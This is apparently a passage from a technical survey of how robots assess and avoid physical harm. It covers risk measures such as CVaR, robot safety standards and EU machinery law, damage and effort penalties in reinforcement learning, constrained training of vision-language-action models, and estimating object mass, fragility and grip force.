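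The formal definition starts from value at risk (VaR), the smallest amount z that losses exceed with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

Z is the uncertain loss, and the integral averages VaR over all levels u between 0 and α. The two measures rank the routes in opposite ways:

| Measure | Route A | Route B | Route it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
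| Expected loss | 30 | 30 | neither |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 50 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 600 | 50 | B |
| Worst case | 1,500 | 50 | B |

The laptop route scores better on VaR because a 2% chance of disaster is below the 5% threshold, so the size of the disaster does not affect the score. A rule that limits the probability of damage has the same weakness, because a 2% chance of losing 1,500 and a 2% chance of losing 15,000 would be equally acceptable.

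Route B has the lower CVaR at every α below 60%, so the choice of 5% doesn't affect the result here. But minimising CVaR can increase the average loss. If each broken glass cost 80, the expected loss on route B would rise to 48, yet its CVaR at 5% would still be lower, at 80 against 600. Route B may still suit a household that can't easily replace a laptop. A company whose robots make thousands of deliveries would lose about 18 more per delivery on average by choosing it, and might prefer to minimise the expected loss.

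CVaR is also hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. If the robot runs route A 100 times, there is a 13% chance that it never damages the laptop. The estimated CVaR would then be 0, and route A would look safer than route B.

### Rules for a sensible risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask what conditions any such measure should satisfy. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible losses. The risk ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit, and all losses are in money. They then propose six axioms, adapted from finance:

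| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ whatever happens, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | Rating a motion as riskier than one that always costs at least as much |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | Counting a certain cost c as more or less than it is |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Changing the ranking when someone converts pounds to pence |
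| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Making two jobs look safer by assessing them separately |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if both losses rise and fall together | Giving credit for spreading risk when both jobs go wrong together |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same probability distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Rating equal gambles differently because different events cause the losses |

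Some popular measures break these rules. Roboticists often add a multiple of the variance to the expected cost, to discourage unpredictable results. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability to one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse and sometimes better. But its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.4375 for the second, so the robot would choose the second, which breaks monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone also list the measure as failing translation invariance, which seems to be a mistake, since adding a fixed cost leaves the variance unchanged.

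VaR is not subadditive, which means the VaR of two combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a robot carries two trays separately, each with an independent 4% chance of a loss of 100. VaR at 5% is 0 for each tray. But the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so VaR for both together is 100. A robot could therefore pass a VaR safety check on every job and still fail the same check when it is applied to the whole day.

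Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms don't determine how cautious a robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone show that a measure satisfies the axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaR at different values of α. They suggest learning the weights from how people judge risk in a particular application.

Majumdar and Pavone doubt that two of the axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, suit low-level control. A humanoid robot, for example, may have one cost for leaning its torso and another for looking away from its target, but it can't perform those two parts of the motion separately. The axioms also cover only a single decision, while a robot makes many in a row. They give an example in which a plan is too risky under CVaR at the start, although it would be acceptable one step later whatever happened in between. Applying the measure step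 by step, with each step's risk included in the assessment of the step before, removes the inconsistency but gives a number that is harder to interpret.

Law invariance is a problem for anyone who accepts the argument about baselines. The two medical treatments have the same distribution of deaths, so a law-invariant measure applied to deaths must rate them as equally risky, but Richens and colleagues consider the second more harmful. One can keep both ideas by applying the risk measure to counterfactual harm instead of the raw outcome, because the distribution of harm differs between the treatments. Whether the axiom is suitable therefore depends on how loss is defined.

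### One number for every harm

Putting all losses in money lets a designer compare a scratched table with a broken glass, but it also allows small savings to outweigh an injury. If the designer values a serious scald at 1,000,000 and a scuffed box at 5, a robot that minimises expected cost will accept up to a 1 in 200,000 chance of scalding someone to avoid one scuff. Most people would object to that trade even if they couldn't name a better price for a scald. Money is also a poor measure of sentimental value, such as that of a cheap mug that belonged to someone's grandmother.

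Designers can first limit the probability of injury, then use money to weigh damage to objects among the actions that remain. The limit has to be above zero because any robot that moves near people carries some risk of injuring them. Majumdar and Pavone make a similar point about extreme caution, observing that an autonomous car that could never risk a crash would never leave the garage. Putting a price on injury as well would make the trade between injury and damage visible, but no number of avoided scuffs can justify exceeding a fixed limit. This approach requires measuring harm to people, objects and the robot separately, including in the formulas for physical damage used in training.

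### Safety standards for robots

Current safety standards mostly protect people, and mostly at work. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), published in its third edition in February 2025, covers the robot itself, and its second part covers complete applications. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the 2025 revision incorporated a previously separate specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people.

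Robots that work without fences may touch people. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 limits both the force and the pressure of contact to prevent injury. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, such as the corner of a tool, and force limits matter most for broad surfaces, such as the robot's arm. Engineers also distinguish quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part, from transient contact, in which it only pushes the person away.

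These limits protect human bodies, so they don't specify how hard a robot may squeeze a loaf of bread. The first part of the standard also doesn't apply to household robots, because its scope, as reproduced by the American standards body ANSI, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A separate ISO document on measuring contact forces, described in iTeh's catalogue entry *Robotics*, covers professional service robots but not consumer ones, although engineers may use its methods for consumer robots if appropriate.

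ISO is revising ISO 12100, its general standard for machinery. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, shows a July 2026 draft that was open for public comment until 14 September. According to DIN's summary, the revision still excludes damage to property.

### European law on machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the system must also record data on its safety-related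 decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

Machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have self-evolving behaviour also need a special conformity assessment. This would probably apply to a learned system that stops an arm before it hits someone, if the system continues to learn, but probably not to a policy that only moves cups. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that stops learning before sale.

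The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly to products. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Trade unions object to this change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that it leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards in the meantime and may lead to weaker ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the change as a reorganisation of the requirements, but acknowledges that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Uncertainty about the content of the new requirements is a stronger objection than the delay, because the same law also postponed the AI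 Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation gives household objects only limited protection. It aims to protect property "where appropriate" and requires that objects held by a machine do not fall. But its detailed safety requirements define hazard and risk in terms of injury or damage to health, and most of them apply only where such a hazard exists. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, which could include some home robots. The Digital Omnibus mentions risks to property in its explanation of safety functions, but it excludes AI intended only for automation or convenience. If a home robot spills coffee on a laptop without endangering anyone, the owner will probably have to rely on a warranty or a claim for compensation.

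## Teaching a policy through penalties for effort and damage

A definition of harm affects a robot's behaviour only if training uses it, usually as a cost. Designers must decide what the cost measures and whether the policy may trade it against task reward or must keep it below a limit.

### Friction work as a cost

Song and colleagues, who blame much risky behaviour on ignorance of affordance, chose effort. In *Learning to Rearrange with Physics-Inspired Risk Awareness*, they charge a robot for the work done against friction when it pushes a box across a floor. For a straight push, the work is

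E = μmgΔx

where μ is the coefficient of friction between box and floor, m is the mass of the box, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and Δx is the distance the box moves. Pushing a 10 kg box one metre takes 0.2 × 10 × 9.81 × 1, or about 20 J, on a slippery floor with μ = 0.2. On a rough floor with μ = 0.8 it takes about 78 J.

A second term covers turning. When a box turns on the spot, its corners scrape further than its middle, so the formula adds up the friction over the whole base. The result is the friction force μmg times the average distance of points on the base from its centre times the angle of the turn. For a square base with half-metre sides, that average distance is about 19 cm, so a quarter turn of the 10 kg box takes about 6 J on the slippery floor and 24 J on the rough one.

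The work in each step is then rescaled:

c(t) = (E(t) − Eₘᵢₙ(t)) / (Eₘₐₓ(t) − Eₘᵢₙ(t))

Eₘᵢₙ and Eₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest amounts of work in any step so far. The cost therefore stays between 0 and 1, and nobody has to know in advance how heavy the boxes are. But the cost only measures work relative to the range seen so far. If the robot's steps have taken between 0 and 4 J, a 1 J push has a cost of 0.25. After one 8 J push, the same 1 J push has a cost of 0.125.

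Song and colleagues tested this cost in simulation on a Fetch robot, which has wheels and an arm. They kept the arm fixed, so the robot could only drive into boxes. In the first task, the floor has a slippery band (μ = 0.2) and a rough band (μ = 0.8), and the robot has to push a 10 kg box to a target on the other band. In the second, it has to push at least one of two boxes out of a circle. The boxes have the same size and shape and are equally far away, but one weighs 10 kg and the other 50 kg. The rewards are:

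| Event | Two-band floor | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 100 × (1 − c(τ)) |
| Robot hits an obstacle | −10 | −10 |
| Robot pushes a box | −0.5 × c(t) | 0 |
| Anything else | −1 | 0 |

The formula for pushing could also be read as −0.5 × c(t)², which would favour easy pushes even more. The term c(τ) is the total work of a run, rescaled against all successful runs so far. A run that matches the successful run with the least work receives 100, and one that matches the successful run with the most work receives 0, the same as a run that runs out of time.

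Suppose a pushing step has a physical penalty of 0.25 on the slippery band and 1 on the rough band. A short route takes six steps on each band, and a longer one takes ten slippery steps and four rough ones. If the robot lost a flat 0.5 for every pushing step, it would lose 6 on the short route and 7 on the long one. With the physical penalty, weighted by 0.5, it loses 0.5 × (6 × 0.25 + 6) = 3.75 on the short route and 0.5 × (10 × 0.25 + 4) = 3.25 on the long one, so training favours the longer route.

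The policies were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. In both tasks, the physical cost reduced the energy used in successful runs, while the final success rate was about the same. Policies trained with the cost clearly preferred the slippery band and the light box, while those trained without it chose about equally between the options.

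Song and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot's own energy output instead of the work done on the box, and rescaling by fixed bounds estimated in advance. In most cases, each change reduced success or increased energy use.

They describe the resulting policies as aware of mass and friction, which may be too strong. The policy receives the positions and orientations of the robot and the boxes, but not their masses. It may have learned which of two particular boxes incurs a smaller penalty when pushed, without learning to recognise a heavy box. In their slides on the work, they list connecting an object's appearance to its physical properties as a future step.

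### Effort is a poor measure of harm

Suppose the light box is a 10 kg glass tank and the heavy one is a 50 kg wooden crate. On the same floor, the crate takes five times as much work to push, so the reward favours pushing the tank. But the tank is more likely to break if it hits the wall. The formula doesn't account for an object's fragility, its value or what stands next to it.

The preference for slippery floors is also questionable. A box moving at 1 m/s when the robot stops pushing is more likely to hit something on the slippery band, where it slides about 25 cm, than on the rough one, where it slides about 6 cm. Song and colleagues themselves give slippery ground as an example of physical risk.

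Effort has some connection to harm. At the same speed, a heavy object hits harder than a light one, and a sudden rise in effort may mean that something is stuck. A simulator can also calculate effort without anyone labelling objects as fragile. But Song and colleagues did not measure damage, so their experiments show only that the policies saved energy.

They do show that a reward can change which object a policy pushes. The policies had the same inputs with and without the physical penalty, so the preference for the light box did not come from being given its mass.

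### Penalties for rough contact

Contact force is more closely related to damage. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot hand to press a block without hitting it. They defined impact m as the increase in force from one step to the next, and set the penalty for each impact to

(1 − a(m)) × m, with a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

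where a(m) is how acceptable the impact is. An impact of 1 N costs about 0.12, while an impact of 3 N costs about 2.6.

The hand received a reward of 1 for pressing with more than 5 N. If it reaches that force in a single step, the penalty is about 5 and the total is about −4. If it builds up the force in five steps of about 1 N, the penalties add up to 0.6 and the total is about 0.4. Pressing gently is therefore worthwhile, but an untrained policy hasn't learned to do so. The policy received penalties for hard contact before it earned the reward, so it learned to avoid touching anything.

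Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for contacts whose penalty the robot had predicted badly, with more weight on light contacts. This encouraged the robot to touch the block and find out what happened. The method also worked on a real hand, including with a "fragile" block that counted as broken if an impact exceeded 3 N.

Penalties caused the same problem in a more recent experiment with tofu. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulated a piece of tofu as many small particles and calculated the stress on each. Maximum stress is the best guide to whether tofu breaks, but it varies too much from run to run to be a useful training signal. The average is steadier but can stay low when a corner is pinched. They therefore combined the average with the median of the most stressed 10% of particles, and squared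 the result so that the penalty rises disproportionately at high stress.

The table shows their results for picking up a cylinder of tofu in simulation:

| Training | Picked up | Maximum stress (kPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32.9 |
| Task reward and stress penalty | 0% | – |
| Task reward and demonstrations | 95% | 23.9 |
| Task reward, stress penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17.8 |

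With only the penalty added, the policy avoided the tofu. Adding twenty demonstrations per task was enough to prevent this. Demonstrations without the penalty left the stress much higher, even though the demonstrators had tried to be gentle. Ikemura and colleagues report that their method reduced stress by 36.5% overall compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

They then tested the policies on a real arm by having it pick up a wet block of foam and weighing the foam before and after. The policy trained only on task reward squeezed out 42% of the water, and the one trained with the penalty and demonstrations squeezed out 10%. Both picked up the foam in all ten trials. The robot had no touch sensors and could not measure stress. It relied on a depth camera and its gripper's position, so the simulated stress affected its behaviour only through training.

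*Tabero* (2026) instead controls force directly. Its policy predicts a suitable contact force from the instruction and camera images, and a controller adjusts the grip to match. Without touch feedback, the robot could no longer regulate its force at all, and a penalty for rough contact would not have replaced that feedback.

### A health value for every object

A force penalty can't detect the damage from coffee spilled into a laptop. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for robot simulators that tracks mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. Every tracked object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses health as it takes damage. An object with several parts has the health of its most damaged part.

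For mechanical damage, the add-on splits the contact forces on a part into two sums. F∥ is the force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is large in knocks and drops. F⊥ is the remaining force, which is meant to capture squeezing and steady pressure. The health lost in one step is

d = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − L, 0)

where α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, L is the load it can withstand, and Λ is how quickly it loses health above that load.

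Suppose the robot puts an object down so that F∥ is 48 N and F⊥ is 10 N. The four objects below all have α = 1 and β = 0.5, so the load is 48 + 5 = 53. The other parameters are the ones Balaji and colleagues used.

| Object | L | Λ | Health lost | Health left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Plate | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Vase | 30 | 10 | 230 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 15 | 100 | 3,800 | 0 |

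The thermal formula multiplies the number of degrees outside an object's safe range by a similar factor. The fluid formula does the same with the number of liquid particles touching the object beyond what it tolerates. For example, a laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each extra one. If a spill leaves 24 particles on it, the laptop loses 20 points per step and is ruined after five steps.

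The health values can help people record safer demonstrations for imitation learning. Balaji and colleagues had people steer a simulated robot through five tasks, such as lifting an egg or pouring water near a laptop. In half the recordings, the operators saw a live health bar for each object. The researchers also combined all the recordings and tried removing either those in which any object's health fell below 95 or only the moments just before damage.

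Without health bars or filtering, the policies often damaged something while completing the task. The counter-wiping policy trained on all the recordings finished every time but kept every object's health above 95 in only 35% of runs. Live health bars and filtering both substantially increased safe completion across the tasks.

Filtering also helped on a real arm, which shelved a cereal box and poured water. The policy trained on filtered recordings behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 runs (15%), compared with 15 of 20 (75%) for a policy trained on recordings made without health bars. Both policies completed the tasks about equally often, at 75% and 70%. People judged safety by whether the robot spilled water on a laptop or toppled something fragile, so the result doesn't depend on the damage formulas being accurate.

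### Adding damage to the reward

For reinforcement learning, Balaji and colleagues subtracted the damage from the task reward:

r = r_task − w(d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

where w is the weight of the penalty. They tried this in three simulated tasks:

| Task | Training | Safe completion before or without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box | Steering an existing policy | 13% | 33% |
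| Move a cup of water | Fine-tuning an existing policy | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate on a counter | Training from scratch | almost 0% | over 80% |

The plate experiment is the most informative because it compares two policies whose training differed only in the penalty. For the other two tasks, the lower figure seems to come from the policy before any reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement could be due to the extra training rather than the penalty.

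Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to get it to the counter. With the penalty, it put the plate down gently. Both policies received only the positions of the gripper and the plate, so neither had any input indicating that plates break. This is strong evidence that a robot can do damage because damage didn't lower its reward during training. The penalty may also have taught the policy what a drop does to a plate, but learning this would not have increased its reward until damage was penalized.

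### How far to trust the damage figures

Balaji and colleagues also used the damage formulas to test GR00T, a VLA model from NVIDIA, without training it further on the tasks. In one simulator, it opened a microwave in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs and did so safely in 8%, and it opened a cabinet or similar single door in 92% and did so safely in 32%. On four tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, GR00T completed 73% of runs overall and 18% safely, while Physical Intelligence's π0 completed 17.5% and none safely.

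These results depend on parameters that people set by hand. A run counted as unsafe if it caused any damage, including to the robot. The microwave starts to lose health at a load of 100 N, so a robot that pushes its door with 101 N fails the test even if a real microwave would be fine. Some settings are hard to justify. A beer bottle has the same 15 N threshold as a wine glass, while a wine bottle's is 50 N.

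The physics is also approximate. Each overload lowers an object's health a little, so several moderate knocks can break a simulated plate, whereas a real plate may show no sign of damage until it cracks. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas simplify fracture, burning and liquids, but argue that the formulas are accurate enough to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. The trials on a real arm give this some support, although they covered only two tasks.

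Even with a perfect damage model, someone would still have to decide how much each object matters. A destroyed wine glass and a destroyed laptop both lose 100 points, so with equal weights a policy is penalised less for destroying one laptop than for destroying two glasses. The model also penalises damage that the task requires, such as cracking an egg for an omelette, unless someone turns off tracking for the egg.

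### Penalties and limits

A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. In the coffee example, the direct path over the laptop was worth 0.67, the detour was worth 0.55, and one direct carry in a hundred ended in a spill. With a penalty of 15 per spill, the direct path is worth 0.67 − 0.15 = 0.52, so the robot takes the detour. If someone then doubles the delivery reward to make the robot more productive but leaves the penalty unchanged, the direct path is worth 1.34 − 0.15 = 1.19 and the detour 1.09, so the robot carries coffee over the laptop again.

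The alternative is to set a limit on the cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a reinforcement learning problem with a separate cost cₜ and a limit b. The policy should maximise expected total reward while satisfying

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

If b allows one spill in a thousand deliveries, the policy cannot always take the direct path, no matter how high the reward. Balaji and colleagues show that their damage values can serve as the cost in such a problem, with b as a damage budget.

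The usual way to train under a limit is to let the penalty adjust itself. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the multiplier changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − b))

where J is the measured average cost and η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

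Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a better default than a fixed penalty whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. People can check whether a system meets a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement and can pass for routine tuning. Finding a suitable penalty may also take many training runs, and it took seven in one of their examples, which involved shrinking a neural network.

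Sometimes no fixed penalty works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is x = 30°. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty p means minimising cos x + p sin x. If p is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit. If p is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which is more cautious than necessary. With an adjustable multiplier, the optimisation can reach 30°, although in this example the multiplier's updates need damping.

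Limits also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose b, and Huang and colleagues avoided a limit on total force because they would have had to know in advance how much force the task needed. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference, such as saving energy, better than a limit.

The multiplier can also make the policy switch back and forth between safe and risky behaviour. In the coffee example with the doubled reward, the robot takes the detour only while λ is above about 24. It doesn't spill on the detour, so λ slowly falls until the direct path scores higher again. With a limit of one spill in a thousand deliveries, the robot would end up taking the direct path about one time in ten. Its average spill rate would meet the limit exactly, but the laptop would still be at risk on those deliveries. Real training changes the policy more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian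 Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such instability a broadly recognised challenge.

### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a VLA model. They started with SPOC, a model trained to imitate demonstrations in simulated homes, and gave it three kinds of task: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from another place. The simulated robot had a cost of 1 each time it violated one of five safety rules:

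- **Corners:** it gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but no longer sees.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages delicate items near its target.
- **Critical points:** it knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something like a lit stove.

The limit was 20% of the cost that the same model reached after ordinary reinforcement learning, a method called FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues also tested FLaRe with a fixed penalty. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run:

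| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its average success rate was about three percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the adjustable multiplier.

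In scenes designed to make every run fail, SafeVLA's average cost was still only 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Unfamiliar colours raised SafeVLA's cost for fetching from under 9 to 15.3. The researchers also ran a policy trained this way on a real two-armed robot and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but they did not report its success or violation rates.

Most of the improvement over FLaRe came from better driving, with corners and blind spots accounting for about 97% of the reduction in cost. The cost from fragile collections fell from 0.25 to 0.025 per run, a large relative drop but a small absolute one. The cost from contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. The training formula adds all five costs together under one multiplier, so a policy can meet the limit by bumping into walls much less often while touching the stove slightly more often. Separate limits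 would prevent this trade. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployment would need costs weighted by severity.

The limit is also generous. For fetching, 20% of FLaRe's cost is almost 9 violations per run, so SafeVLA could average 8 and still meet the limit.

### Objections to limiting the average

Tayal and Nambi (2026) object in *ShieldVLA* that SafeVLA limits safety violations only on average, which permits occasional serious ones, and that it penalises them in every situation, which can make the policy too cautious. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. When the estimate is that it can, the policy learns only from task reward; otherwise, it learns only to get back to safety.

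Tayal and Nambi compared SafeVLA and ShieldVLA in five simulated environments, counting a run as a success only if it had no violations. SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of fetching runs and ShieldVLA in 49%. When a robot arm had to reach past an obstacle, the figures were 34% and 45%. Across all five environments, ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average. Much of the benefit seems to come from separating the two goals. In a navigation task, using the same safety network as an ordinary penalty gave a success rate of 33% instead of 54%. But ShieldVLA still failed to complete about half of the fetching runs safely, and Tayal and Nambi have not tested it on a physical robot.

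*VLSA* (2025) raises the more basic objection that training can make violations less likely, but nothing checks the policy's actions against explicit physical limits while the robot is running. The penalties used in training therefore can't prevent a violation in a situation where that training doesn't help. This objection also applies to ShieldVLA.

All of these methods also need examples of harm or near-harm to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in simple one-room scenes without the specially designed hazards, its cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, worse than FLaRe with a fixed penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA model on costs predicted by a video world model, so the policy can learn from predicted accidents instead of real ones.

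## Finding out what an object does without breaking it

Simulated and predicted accidents prepare a policy for the kinds of object in the simulator or the training videos. The mug on a particular desk may be different, and the properties that matter most for its safety are often invisible. A camera may not show whether an opaque mug contains coffee, how slippery the glaze is, or whether someone has glued the handle back on. The robot could find out by tilting the mug, pushing it or pulling on the handle, but any of these could cause the damage it is supposed to avoid.

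Some properties can be tested with less risk of damage than others. A robot can measure a mug's weight by lifting it a few millimetres, which usually leaves it unharmed. Breaking strength is harder to measure, because the only direct test is to load the mug until it breaks. Breaking a hundred similar mugs would give a good estimate for the next one, but it would add the cost of a hundred mugs.

### Guessing from appearance

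People can tell that a drinking glass is more fragile than a plastic bottle without touching either. In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) trained a vision-language model to make such judgements. Their dataset has 39,600 annotations from crowd workers and 417,000 that the researchers generated automatically from object categories. It covers eight properties of household objects, including mass, fragility, contents and whether a container is sealed. For properties that vary by degree, the workers compared pictures of two objects, because few people could rate how deformable a sponge is on a scale of 1 to 10.

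The VLM looks at one object at a time and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object is fragile. The object's score s is the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The predicted probability that people will call object A more fragile than object B is then

P(A > B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for a wine glass and 0.2 for a tin mug, with the remaining probability on "no". The scores are then 4 and 0.25, so the VLM predicts with 94% probability that people will call the glass more fragile. Training adjusts the VLM so that its predictions match the workers' choices.

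The table shows how often each method agreed with the workers on objects outside the training set. The "name only" method is a language model that received the object's category but no picture.

| Property | Most common answer | Name only | VLM before training | VLM after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 42% | 73% | 62% | 80% |
| Fragility | 65% | 65% | 78% | 95% |
| Contents | 40% | 51% | 35% | 83% |
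| Can carry liquid | 56% | 92% | 59% | 88% |
| Is sealed | 81% | 81% | 74% | 87% |

The researchers told the workers to record only contents that were clearly visible and identifiable, so the improvement on contents may not extend to full mugs whose contents are hidden. The workers judged fragility by which object a person would handle more carefully, so the 95% figure measures agreement with people's guesses about photographs. If a cup has a crack on the far side, the VLM and the workers could agree and both be wrong. Gao and colleagues left out friction because it is hard to estimate without interaction.

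They then had GPT-4 query the VLM about the objects in a scene before planning a task. Its plans were correct in 88% of 51 scenarios, compared with 57% with the untrained VLM and 33% with no VLM. With a real arm, the system completed 9 of 10 tasks, such as moving the most fragile object aside, compared with 4 of 10 with the untrained VLM. The researchers made sure that the arm carried out every step successfully, so this experiment tested the plans, not how gently the robot handled objects.

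### How hard to grip

Knowing that one mug is heavier than another doesn't tell a robot how hard to grip either one. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysQuantAgent* that a robot has to set its initial grip force before touching the object gives it any feedback. Too little force lets the object slip, and too much may deform or break it.

Simple mechanics shows which properties matter. If two fingers each press on the sides of a mug with force N, friction can support a weight of up to 2μN. To lift a mug of mass m, the robot therefore needs

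N ≥ mg / 2μ

With μ = 0.4, an empty 300 g mug needs at least 3.7 N per finger, and the same mug with 300 g of coffee in it needs 7.4 N. Halving μ has the same effect as doubling the mass, so a robot that estimates the mass accurately can still drop the mug if it overestimates the friction. The formula gives only the minimum force. The maximum depends on how fragile the object is, and for a ripe peach it may be only slightly higher than the minimum.

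Yokomizo and colleagues tested how well current VLMs estimate mass in kilograms. They filmed about 300 everyday objects weighing between 1 g and 5 kg. Before estimating, the VLM can choose visual aids: a box around the object, its measured width and height, or a cross-section drawn by an image generator. The score for each object is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, so estimating 400 g for a 500 g object scores 0.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.78 without aids and 0.81 with the most helpful one. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.72 and 0.75.

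An average of 0.8 is good enough for many objects if the robot adds a margin to its grip, but the errors are largest where a robot most needs help. The laser in a depth sensor can pass through glass, which makes a glass object seem further away and therefore larger than it is. The generated cross-sections sometimes contained objects that did not exist, and the mass estimate was too high. A more capable VLM may guess better, but its images still won't show what is inside a ceramic object.

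The researchers also used the estimates to set how tightly a real robot arm gripped objects, and they show a case where an older method's estimate made the grip too weak to lift the object. They don't report how often the arm dropped or damaged things.

### Gentle probing

A robot can correct a poor guess by touching the object lightly and updating its estimate. Take the opaque mugs from earlier, of which 30% are full. The robot lifts one a few millimetres, keeping it level, and the load on its motors registers as either heavy or light. Suppose 90% of full mugs register as heavy, but so do 20% of empty ones, because some mugs have thick walls. If this one registers as heavy, Bayes' rule gives

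P(full | heavy) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If the mug registers as light, the probability that it is full falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. For a tilt that spills 90% of full mugs, one small lift therefore changes the predicted spill probability from 0.27 to 0.59 if the mug registers as heavy, or to less than 0.05 if it registers as light.

Lifting the mug again and getting a second heavy reading would raise the probability that it is full to 0.90 if the errors in the two readings were independent. They probably aren't, because an empty mug with thick walls will register as heavy every time. The robot would learn more from a different test, such as moving the mug slightly sideways and feeling whether anything sloshes.

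Pushing has a similar ambiguity. The force needed to keep a box sliding at a steady speed depends only on the product of its mass and the coefficient of friction, μ. A 10 kg box with μ = 0.4 and a 20 kg box with μ = 0.2 both take about 39 N, but if the robot stops pushing, the second slides twice as far. To tell them apart, the robot would have to lift a corner or measure how quickly the box speeds up under a known force.

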